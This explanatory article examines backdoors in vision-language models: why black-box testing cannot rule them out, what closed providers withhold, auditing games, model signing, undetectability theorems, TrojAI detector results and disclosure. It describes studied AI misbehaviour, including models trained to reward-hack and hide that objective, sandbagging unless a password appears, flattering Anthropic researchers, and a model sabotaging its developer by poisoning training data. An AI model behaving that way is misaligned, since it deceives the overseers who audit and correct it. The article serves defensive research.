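Companies generally sell embeddings from models separate from the VLMs they sell for answering questions. A customer can use these embeddings to help test the embedding model, but not the VLM. Documentation from Pydantic, which makes programming tools, lists embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Voyage AI and Cohere. Anthropic doesn't offer its own embedding model.

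Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces InertiaGuard, which checks the reasoning a VLM writes before its answer. It looks for image-based steps where the reasoning shifts sharply but the model shows little uncertainty. The check requires the reasoning itself, but Claude's own interface provides at most a summary, and its OpenAI-compatible interface omits the reasoning. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which covers image generators, proposes that providers share intermediate outputs with auditors because ordinary queries reveal little.

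### What random testing can establish

A customer who gets only text can still test a VLM on a large number of ordinary pictures. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, can recognise any wrong answer, and finds none. If the model fails on a share p of such photographs, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about one in 1,000 photographs of this kind.

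Now suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger, as in the earlier ambulance example, turns up by accident in one photograph out of ten million. The chance that these 3,000 include it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{3000}\approx 0.03\%$$

To have a 95% chance of including it, the tester would need about 30 million photographs.

The 0.1% limit is still correct, but only for photographs chosen in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. The same model can fail on fewer than one in a million ordinary photographs and on nearly all of the attacker's, so success on any number of ordinary photographs puts no limit on how often it fails on the attacker's.

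A tester could instead add possible triggers to pictures, but there are far too many to try. A black-and-white patch of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible patterns. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, the patch can go in 48,841 places, which makes about 3.2 billion combinations for one patch size and two colours. Some backdoors respond to inexact triggers, which would reduce the number of attempts, but a tester can't know in advance whether a backdoor does. Triggers can also depend on things outside a single picture. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions dates, languages, permission to use tools, and sequences of several messages, and concludes that exhaustive testing is impossible.

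### Tests on commercial models

Published backdoor tests of commercial VLMs are hard to find, and the closest well-documented work concerns text. Hasan and Hossain describe tests of a method called Chain-of-Scrutiny on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and the open-weight Llama 3. The method asks the model to reason step by step, then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The two may not match if a backdoor links the trigger directly to the target answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny caught more than 80% of triggered inputs in most of the tests.

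To measure a detection rate like this, researchers need inputs they already know are triggered. The tests therefore show that someone with only text access can catch certain known backdoors in a commercial model, but not whether OpenAI or Google released a model with a backdoor. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a paper on auditing text classifiers, also groups Chain-of-Scrutiny with methods that judge single inputs.

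Chain-of-Scrutiny may be less effective on VLMs. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* notes that a visual trigger can redirect a model's reasoning while keeping it coherent, as the *ReShift* attack does. The reasoning would then support the attacker's answer, leaving no mismatch for the check to detect.

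## What do closed systems conceal, and what risks do they avoid?

Customers of a closed VLM can't see most of what they would need to check it for a backdoor. Each thing the provider withholds rules out a different check.

| What the provider keeps private | What outsiders can't do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Search it for poisoned examples, or retrain without them |
| Weights | Search for triggers by optimisation, record activations, or compare the model with a trusted version |
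| Origins of components | Find out whether the model contains an encoder with a known fault |
| Input and output filters | Tell whether an odd answer came from the model or from a filter |
| Changes of version | Repeat an earlier test on the same model |

Providers publish some information about training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an EU AI Act disclosure for a closed model that takes both images and text. It reports more than a billion training images from public sources, partners and synthetic data. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, which it lists only as a source of text. It also mentions third-party image-text datasets but doesn't name them. If researchers found poisoned images in a public dataset, they couldn't tell from this summary whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on them.

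The summary is also vague about what other developers contributed. GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, but the summary doesn't mention whether it has a separate image encoder or, if it does, where the encoder came from. OpenAI generated some of the training data with third-party models that it doesn't name. If one of those models had a backdoor, its output could have included poisoned examples.

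Filters make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI combines refusals learned by the model with separate classifiers and later analysis of how people use the service. If a tester adds a patch to a picture and gets a refusal, the patch may have activated a backdoor, or a filter may have reacted to the picture. A filter could also hide a backdoor by blocking its output during the test. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk differently, so two testers may not get the same answer to the same input.

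A closed model can also change without its name changing. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores for its older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A customer who tested a model in March can't assume the results still apply in June. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the file and repeat the test on the same weights.

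### What keeping the weights private prevents

Closed access removes one of the easiest routes for an attacker, because outsiders can't download the model, add a backdoor and republish it under a similar name unless somebody steals the weights. It also removes the risk from malicious files like the altered chat templates on Hugging Face.

Closed models are also easier to repair. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have built from them. A provider can replace a faulty closed model for everyone and search its records for inputs that might have contained the trigger.

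| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can distribute an altered version | Anyone | The provider, or someone who has compromised it |
| Who can examine the weights | Anyone | The provider and auditors it admits |
| Who can monitor use | Each person or company running a copy | The provider |
| What happens when someone finds a fault | Each user has to replace their own copy | The provider can replace the model for all customers |
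| How far a fault in the original spreads | To copies and models built from it | To every customer of that version |

These advantages depend on how well the provider looks after its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had not treated the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models as a source of risk. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but now considered it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

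Nobody has linked that failure to a backdoor. However, developers use human feedback to train models, so poisoned examples could enter through a platform that a company doesn't watch closely. Outsiders learned about the gap only because Anthropic published it.

### Insiders and customer fine-tuning

Employees and contractors can have access that the public lacks. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that an insider who can edit a safety filter's training data could plant a backdoor in the filter, and they suggest restricting access to that data. Customers can't examine the filter, so the provider has to find any such backdoor itself.

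The insider could also be an AI system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists eight ways Anthropic thinks a model might sabotage the company's work, including by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic was assessing this risk, not reporting that it had happened.

Insiders could also tamper with an open-weight model, but outsiders can at least scan the released weights. For a closed model, the same people may be responsible for preventing tampering, detecting it and deciding whether to disclose it.

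Fine-tuning services let some outside data into a closed model. In experiments on language models, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite moderation systems (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*). Moderation looks for harmful content, but a poisoned example can look harmless on its own.

Fine-tuning normally affects only one customer's version, but that version may have many users. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a closed VLM on product photographs from a contractor and builds the fine-tuned model into its website. If the contractor poisoned the photographs, everyone who uses the website is exposed. Testing the provider's original model would not find the backdoor, because that model is clean.

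### The argument for deeper audits

An outside auditor could check a closed model on the public's behalf, but which checks are possible depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. The paper covers AI systems in general, but several of its arguments apply directly to backdoors.

An auditor can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues give backdoors as an example of a failure that ordinary test sets tend to miss. A developer who knows the auditor's tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

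Querying a model can reveal a fault, but no finite number of good answers can rule one out without further assumptions. Internal access gives auditors another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of neutral answers. A failed classifier still wouldn't prove the flattery absent, because the classifier itself may be poor.

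An auditor who has the weights can use optimisation to search for inputs that trigger the unwanted behaviour, as in trigger inversion. The auditor can also search for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, which may be easier than finding such an input because the model represents whole concepts internally. Fine-tuning the model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

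Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor could use the data to look for poisoned examples and trace a fault to its source. Most open-weight models don't come with this material, so an auditor with full access to a closed model could investigate it more thoroughly than the public can investigate most open-weight ones.

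From this, Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that audits requiring more scrutiny need more access. They don't argue that access is enough. An auditor with every file can still use poor methods or depend too heavily on the company being audited.

### Security, trade secrets and supervised access

Companies have reasons to refuse this access. An auditor who receives the weights could leak them, and training methods and data are trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

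*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing by query more carefully, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit because it provides direct evidence about the system and carries less risk than stronger access. The same tests can also work on models with different designs. The results show how the system behaves in use, but only if the provider gives auditors the same version and filters as everyone else. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two titles suggest.

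Auditors don't necessarily need to take the weights away. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- Technical: the auditor sends an analysis to the provider's servers and receives the results. The auditor could develop it on a mock model first.
- Physical: the auditor works on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
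- Legal: confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

Even an auditor working remotely could reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of weights and activations, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling a developer's objections to particular requests. They also note that employees who leave for a competitor may be a greater threat to trade secrets than auditors.

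Backdoor scanning seems well suited to supervised access. A provider could run trigger inversion on its own computers and give the auditor the scores, the recovered patterns and a record of what ran. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the provider scanned the model its customers use.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, no external audit of a leading closed model was publicly known to have used more than queries and limited documentation. Companies have since shared more. Anthropic (2025) removed some sensitive passages from a published report on sabotage risk but showed them to METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on unpublished material and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, so supervised access can lead to public criticism. In both cases, METR reviewed arguments about other risks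 and did not scan a model for backdoors.

### What auditing games have found

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find something that other researchers have deliberately put in a model. In Anthropic's 2025 game, four teams examined a text model with an objective hidden from them. The model had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how its answers are judged. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

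The researchers had trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Anthropic later wrote that it had needed heavy-handed training to create a coherent objective, then intensive further training to stop the model from readily revealing it. The game also introduced a technique in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. This can expose information the model has learned to leave out of its answers, much as Microsoft's scanner gets poisoned models to leak training examples.

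The result doesn't give a detection rate for backdoors, because a hidden objective can influence many of a model's answers, giving investigators many more chances to notice it than a backdoor does. The game also had no clean models, so it couldn't measure the teams' false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that also included clean models. One team fine-tuned five versions of a 70-billion-parameter text model. Some were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the input contained a password. The clean versions had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead a second team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

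| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading answers, trying prompts and measuring activations | Training the models further |
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the investigators missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. They relied too much on answers and prompts, which made harmless oddities look suspicious. Classifiers that read the activations identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. In the second phase, training the missed model on a single correct answer greatly improved its performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging.

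Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

The same precaution may not work on an ordinary backdoor. A sandbagging model answers badly on normal inputs, so an auditor can correct its answers through training and see the improvement. A backdoored VLM already answers those inputs correctly, so the training would produce no improvement to measure, and the backdoor might survive.

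### A benchmark of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on a larger scale with AuditBench. They trained 56 versions of a text model, covering 14 hidden behaviours, and used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was right.

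| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuing an answer that the investigator has started | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best results, a second AI model generated varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools that produced those results did no better than ordinary chat.

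Only the last tool in the table needs internal access, and it made the agent less successful. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Other white-box tools helped on some models. In one group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

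In one behaviour that resembled a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. Making the model write users' messages helped because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the four versions of this model.

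This is evidence that more access doesn't always produce a better audit, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box method, and AuditBench didn't test trigger inversion or the other scanners designed for backdoors. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also use internal information better.

The benchmark's black-box tools also require more control than many customers have. An investigator has to write the start of the model's answer, make the model write the user's turn, or send text without the usual chat markers. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting developers write the start of an answer because people had used this to get around its safeguards. The change makes misuse harder, but it also means customers can no longer use this technique for auditing.

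### What providers disclose about backdoors

In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it found no evidence of dangerous, coherent hidden goals, but knows of no way to rule out every behaviour that appears only in certain situations. It expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

The report argues in part that accidents rarely produce subtle hidden behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, small changes to normal training did not readily create coherent or subtle misalignment. This is some evidence against an accidental hidden goal, but little evidence against a deliberate backdoor, which an attacker can test to see whether it works.

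OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes filtering for quality, duplicates, personal information and illegal content, but doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors. The form OpenAI filled in has no question about either, so OpenAI may check for them without describing the checks there.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU form asks developers how much data of each type they used, where it came from, and how they handled copyright and illegal content. It also asks for a summary of the most relevant web domains. OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, but named no domains. Withholding the names, like keeping CLIP's list of sources private, hinders both attackers and outside inspectors.

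In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance that gives researchers and companies common terms for poisoning, supply-chain attacks and other threats. According to the OECD, it also pairs each type of attack with possible defences and their limitations. A company can use it to plan its checks, but it doesn't require anyone to test for backdoors or publish the results.

### What a signature proves

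Model signing can show who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signing software calculates a hash of the file, and the publisher signs the hash with a private key. A user recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on a model-sharing site shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its developer trained. They recommend signing each model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads, deploys or builds on the model.

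A signed model can still contain a backdoor. If a company unknowingly trains a VLM on poisoned images and signs the result, everyone who downloads it gets a genuine file with a backdoor. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing doesn't resolve every question about a model, and proposed adding signed records of how developers built it. Those records could help investigators trace a poisoned dataset, but wouldn't show that it was poisoned.

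Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes releases in which developers sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which an attacker can change. Signing the whole package and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent that attack. But users don't always check. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users still have to check the signatures manually at download.

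Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. The copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy. They can sign it too, but their signature doesn't prove that they only quantized the original.

A user could test this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to recreate a file exactly. Missing details included the computer and software used for the conversion, both of which can slightly change the stored numbers.

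The problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai exactly recreated seven of eight files from four repositories after working out two kinds of missing setting. For comparison, volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used operating system, and get identical files. An exact match would show that the person who made the quantized copy had not secretly altered it, but it would not rule out a backdoor in the original weights, which an honest conversion could preserve.

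Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so only the provider can verify a signature on them. Liu and Tsai mention special hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In principle, a provider could use something similar to show customers that the model has not changed since an audit, without revealing the weights.

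## Is there a limit to what access to weights can reveal?

There is a limit for some kinds of neural network. Researchers have proved that an attacker can give certain simple networks a backdoor that no practical test will find, even one with access to all the weights, if some widely trusted cryptographic assumptions hold. No such proof covers a trained VLM of practical size.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues began this line of work with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, without the bank finding out.

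### What "undetectable" means

Papers on backdoors often call an attack undetectable because several existing detectors missed it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use a much stricter definition. They compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest algorithm's models from the honest one's:

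$$\Big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here A is any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, h is an honestly trained model, and h̃ is a backdoored one. The number n sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) is a quantity that eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any power of n as n grows.

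Suppose a test flags 5% of models without backdoors. If the backdoor is undetectable, the test also flags 5% of backdoored models, give or take a negligible amount, so it is practically no better than flagging 5% of models at random.

The definition doesn't rule out detection by a test with unlimited computing time, and it applies only to a particular honest algorithm. A backdoor that is undetectable among models from one algorithm might be detectable among models from another.

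### What the 2022 theorems cover

| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Classifiers and models that predict a number, from any training procedure | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained with an algorithm called Random Fourier Features | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
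| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

Under the black-box theorem, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definitions don't cover models that write text, but the result doesn't depend on a model's size or design, so there is little reason to expect that it would be easier to rule out a backdoor in a large closed VLM by querying it.

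This theorem doesn't limit what the weights can reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that someone who can examine the model may be able to detect this kind of backdoor. If anything, the result strengthens the case for giving auditors the weights.

The white-box theorems set a limit, but for far fewer models. Random Fourier Features fixes the hidden layer's weights at random values and trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient scanner that could find the backdoor could also be used to solve lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect data from future quantum computers.

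The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This claim is broader than its white-box theorems, which don't cover modern networks that have many layers and are usually trained in full. The researchers describe the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

The Random Fourier Features backdoor is well hidden, but it also gives its owner little advantage, because an outsider could do as much damage without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides.

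### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a much wider range of networks, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The theorem compares backdoored models with honest models that have also been scrambled this way.

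Developers don't scramble ordinary VLMs this way, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical. A customer who received a scrambled model could also refuse to use it.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network must meet three conditions:

- its first layer reduces the size of the input using random weights that training never changes;
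- in the remaining layers, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and the reverse;
- its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor lets the attacker change an input while keeping the model's output almost the same, which could make the model miss something it should notice.

Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the statistical difference between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), where n is now the number of input values and m is the number of values the first layer produces. With a million input values and m = 100, the bound is 0.01. A tester given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could then guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

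The researchers demonstrated the backdoor on 784-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes, using a network whose first layer produced 256 values. For these sizes, the same formula gives 0.57, which would allow a tester to be right up to about 79% of the time. They leave the exact figure for a network of this size to future work, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but not that it is undetectable at this size. The theorem doesn't cover CLIP either, because OpenAI trained its encoders from scratch instead of freezing a random first layer.

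Two papers from May 2026 deal with more realistic image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 white-box proof doesn't apply to them. That proof compares backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. A proof for a deep network must also track the backdoor's effect through every layer. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the paper still obtains an undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

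In experiments in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), defences that operate on a model's weights failed against the paper's backdoor. The paper includes a formal proof for an idealised setting but, by its own account, does not prove full white-box undetectability for real trained networks.

### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

The white-box attackers in these theorems tamper with random numbers or weights. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this makes a difference.

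Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. An attacker who implants a backdoor through poisoned labels has to teach the model this rule using examples. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't reliably implant it with poisoned labels either.

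Kaneko tested this on four text-only language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept secret part of the rule that determined which inputs were triggers. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs, after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

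| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The backdoored models memorised training examples without learning the hard rule. They classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

The theorem concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not detecting whether a model has one. It also assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually doesn't. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to obtain examples from the model itself. This worked when the trigger required up to eight text strings together, but most attempts failed with ten. The search also used the backdoor's exact target response, which an inspector might not know.

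An attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights can avoid this limit. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even an inspector with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. If so, trigger inversion would fail, although the inspector might still notice that the weights look unusual.

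### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 60. The program calculates 17 + 60 = 77 and 25 − 60 = −35, which becomes 65 after adding 100. It then adds 77 and 65, which gives 142, or 42 after dropping the first digit. The user gets the right answer without asking for 17 + 25. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rare.

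Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models that are accurate on average but may have a backdoor. They work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, rather than relying on its response to the suspicious input itself. The attacker can't have corrupted most of the responses to random inputs without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The result is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The method needs only black-box access, so in principle a customer of a closed model could use it.

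The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. If they are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can clean the model's answers one input at a time. If they are close to a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few parts of the input, the defender can produce a whole clean model. The researchers also prove that secure backdoor removal can't work for every possible kind of data.

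A formula that estimates a house's price from its size and age might meet these conditions, but nobody has shown that correct answers to questions about photographs do. The theorems therefore don't provide a way to clean a VLM. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could eventually work on real models.

A simpler defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise a trigger if the change it makes to the input is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and countering that with more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, so that averaging them gives the attacker's answer.

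A customer could instead try to prevent backdoors by requiring the company training the model to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. But the attacker in the 2022 white-box theorems does follow the procedure, except for choosing the random numbers dishonestly, so the customer would have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that this approach suits a company that only provides computing power, and is much harder to use when the company also designs the training.

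### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest practical test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence. It started in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The test scenario was a customer who had received a finished model and had little or no access to its training data.

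*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 datasets containing a total of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text models for tasks such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models | 6 | 2,568 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
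| Models that locate objects in pictures | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

None of the datasets was for VLMs, and large language models made up only 1% of the total. The largest had nine billion parameters.

Two detection methods stood out. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the team had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion took more computation but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

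Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. This suggests that they may also transfer poorly to VLMs, which combine images and language.

False alarms were a major problem throughout, because detectors often mistook ordinary errors or adversarial examples for backdoors. To reduce them, the organisers tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. In at least one language-model round, they also accepted only strong backdoors, requiring every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Models outside the programme may have more ordinary faults and weaker backdoors, and both would make detection harder.

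The final report describes completely removing a backdoor without harming the model as an unsolved problem. It also calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The claim about detection is too broad for simple triggers, which Microsoft's scanner often finds in text models, but it is consistent with the difficulty of finding triggers that depend on meaning.

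Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also advise combining careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, ordinary computer security, and monitoring during use. These safeguards rely on different kinds of evidence, so a backdoor that gets past a weight scanner might still show up in the model's history or behaviour.

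### From known attacks to unknown ones

Suppose a scanner catches 950 of 1,000 models that researchers backdoored with one method. Its detection rate for new models backdoored the same way is probably between 94% and 96%. The test gives no such range for a different method, even if the researchers add more models made with the first.

If a share q of the backdoors in circulation resemble those in the test, and the scanner catches a share d of the others, its overall detection rate is

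$$0.95\,q+d\,(1-q)$$

With q = 0.5, the overall detection rate could be anywhere from 47.5%, if the scanner misses every unfamiliar backdoor, to 97.5%, if it catches them all. The test measures only the 0.95 detection rate for familiar backdoors. Nobody knows q, and an attacker can lower it by studying published scanners and choosing a method they miss.

A small change in how a backdoor is designed can make it harder to detect from a model's activations. In one TrojAI experiment on 40 language models, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from these activations whether a model's backdoor was active. When the model had learned to give the target response immediately after the trigger, the best classifier for each backdoor had an average AUC of 99.8%. When the response could appear anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 86.5%. The researchers trained these classifiers on examples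 containing the real trigger, which an inspector facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

TrojAI kept its test models secret, which stopped teams from tailoring detectors to individual models. But each round supplied training models of the same general kind, so a good score showed that a detector worked on new examples of a familiar problem. A harder test would leave one type of attack out of the detector's development and measure performance on that type separately. Even then, the result would apply only to the attacks the testers thought to include.

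A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it defines attacks by what the attacker controls. Kaneko's theorem applies to any backdoor that enters only through poisoned labels, but it doesn't provide a scanner and doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights.

Backdoors discovered outside research won't answer this question either, because most will be ones that existing tools can find, like the malicious chat templates on Hugging Face.

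## What should researchers publish about backdoors, and whom should they tell first?

Researchers should first tell whoever can still reduce the harm. Whom they tell and how much they can safely publish depend on whether they have found a new technique, a compromised model or a flaw in a closed service. The long-established procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities doesn't fit backdoors well.

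### How disclosure works in software security

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a certain image file lets an attacker take over a phone. Announcing this immediately would warn users, but it would also alert criminals before anyone could fix the flaw. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher privately reports the flaw to the phone's maker, which reproduces it, writes a fix and sends it to users before the researcher publishes the details. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them.

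Researchers usually set a deadline so that a company can't put off the fix forever. The usual period is 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

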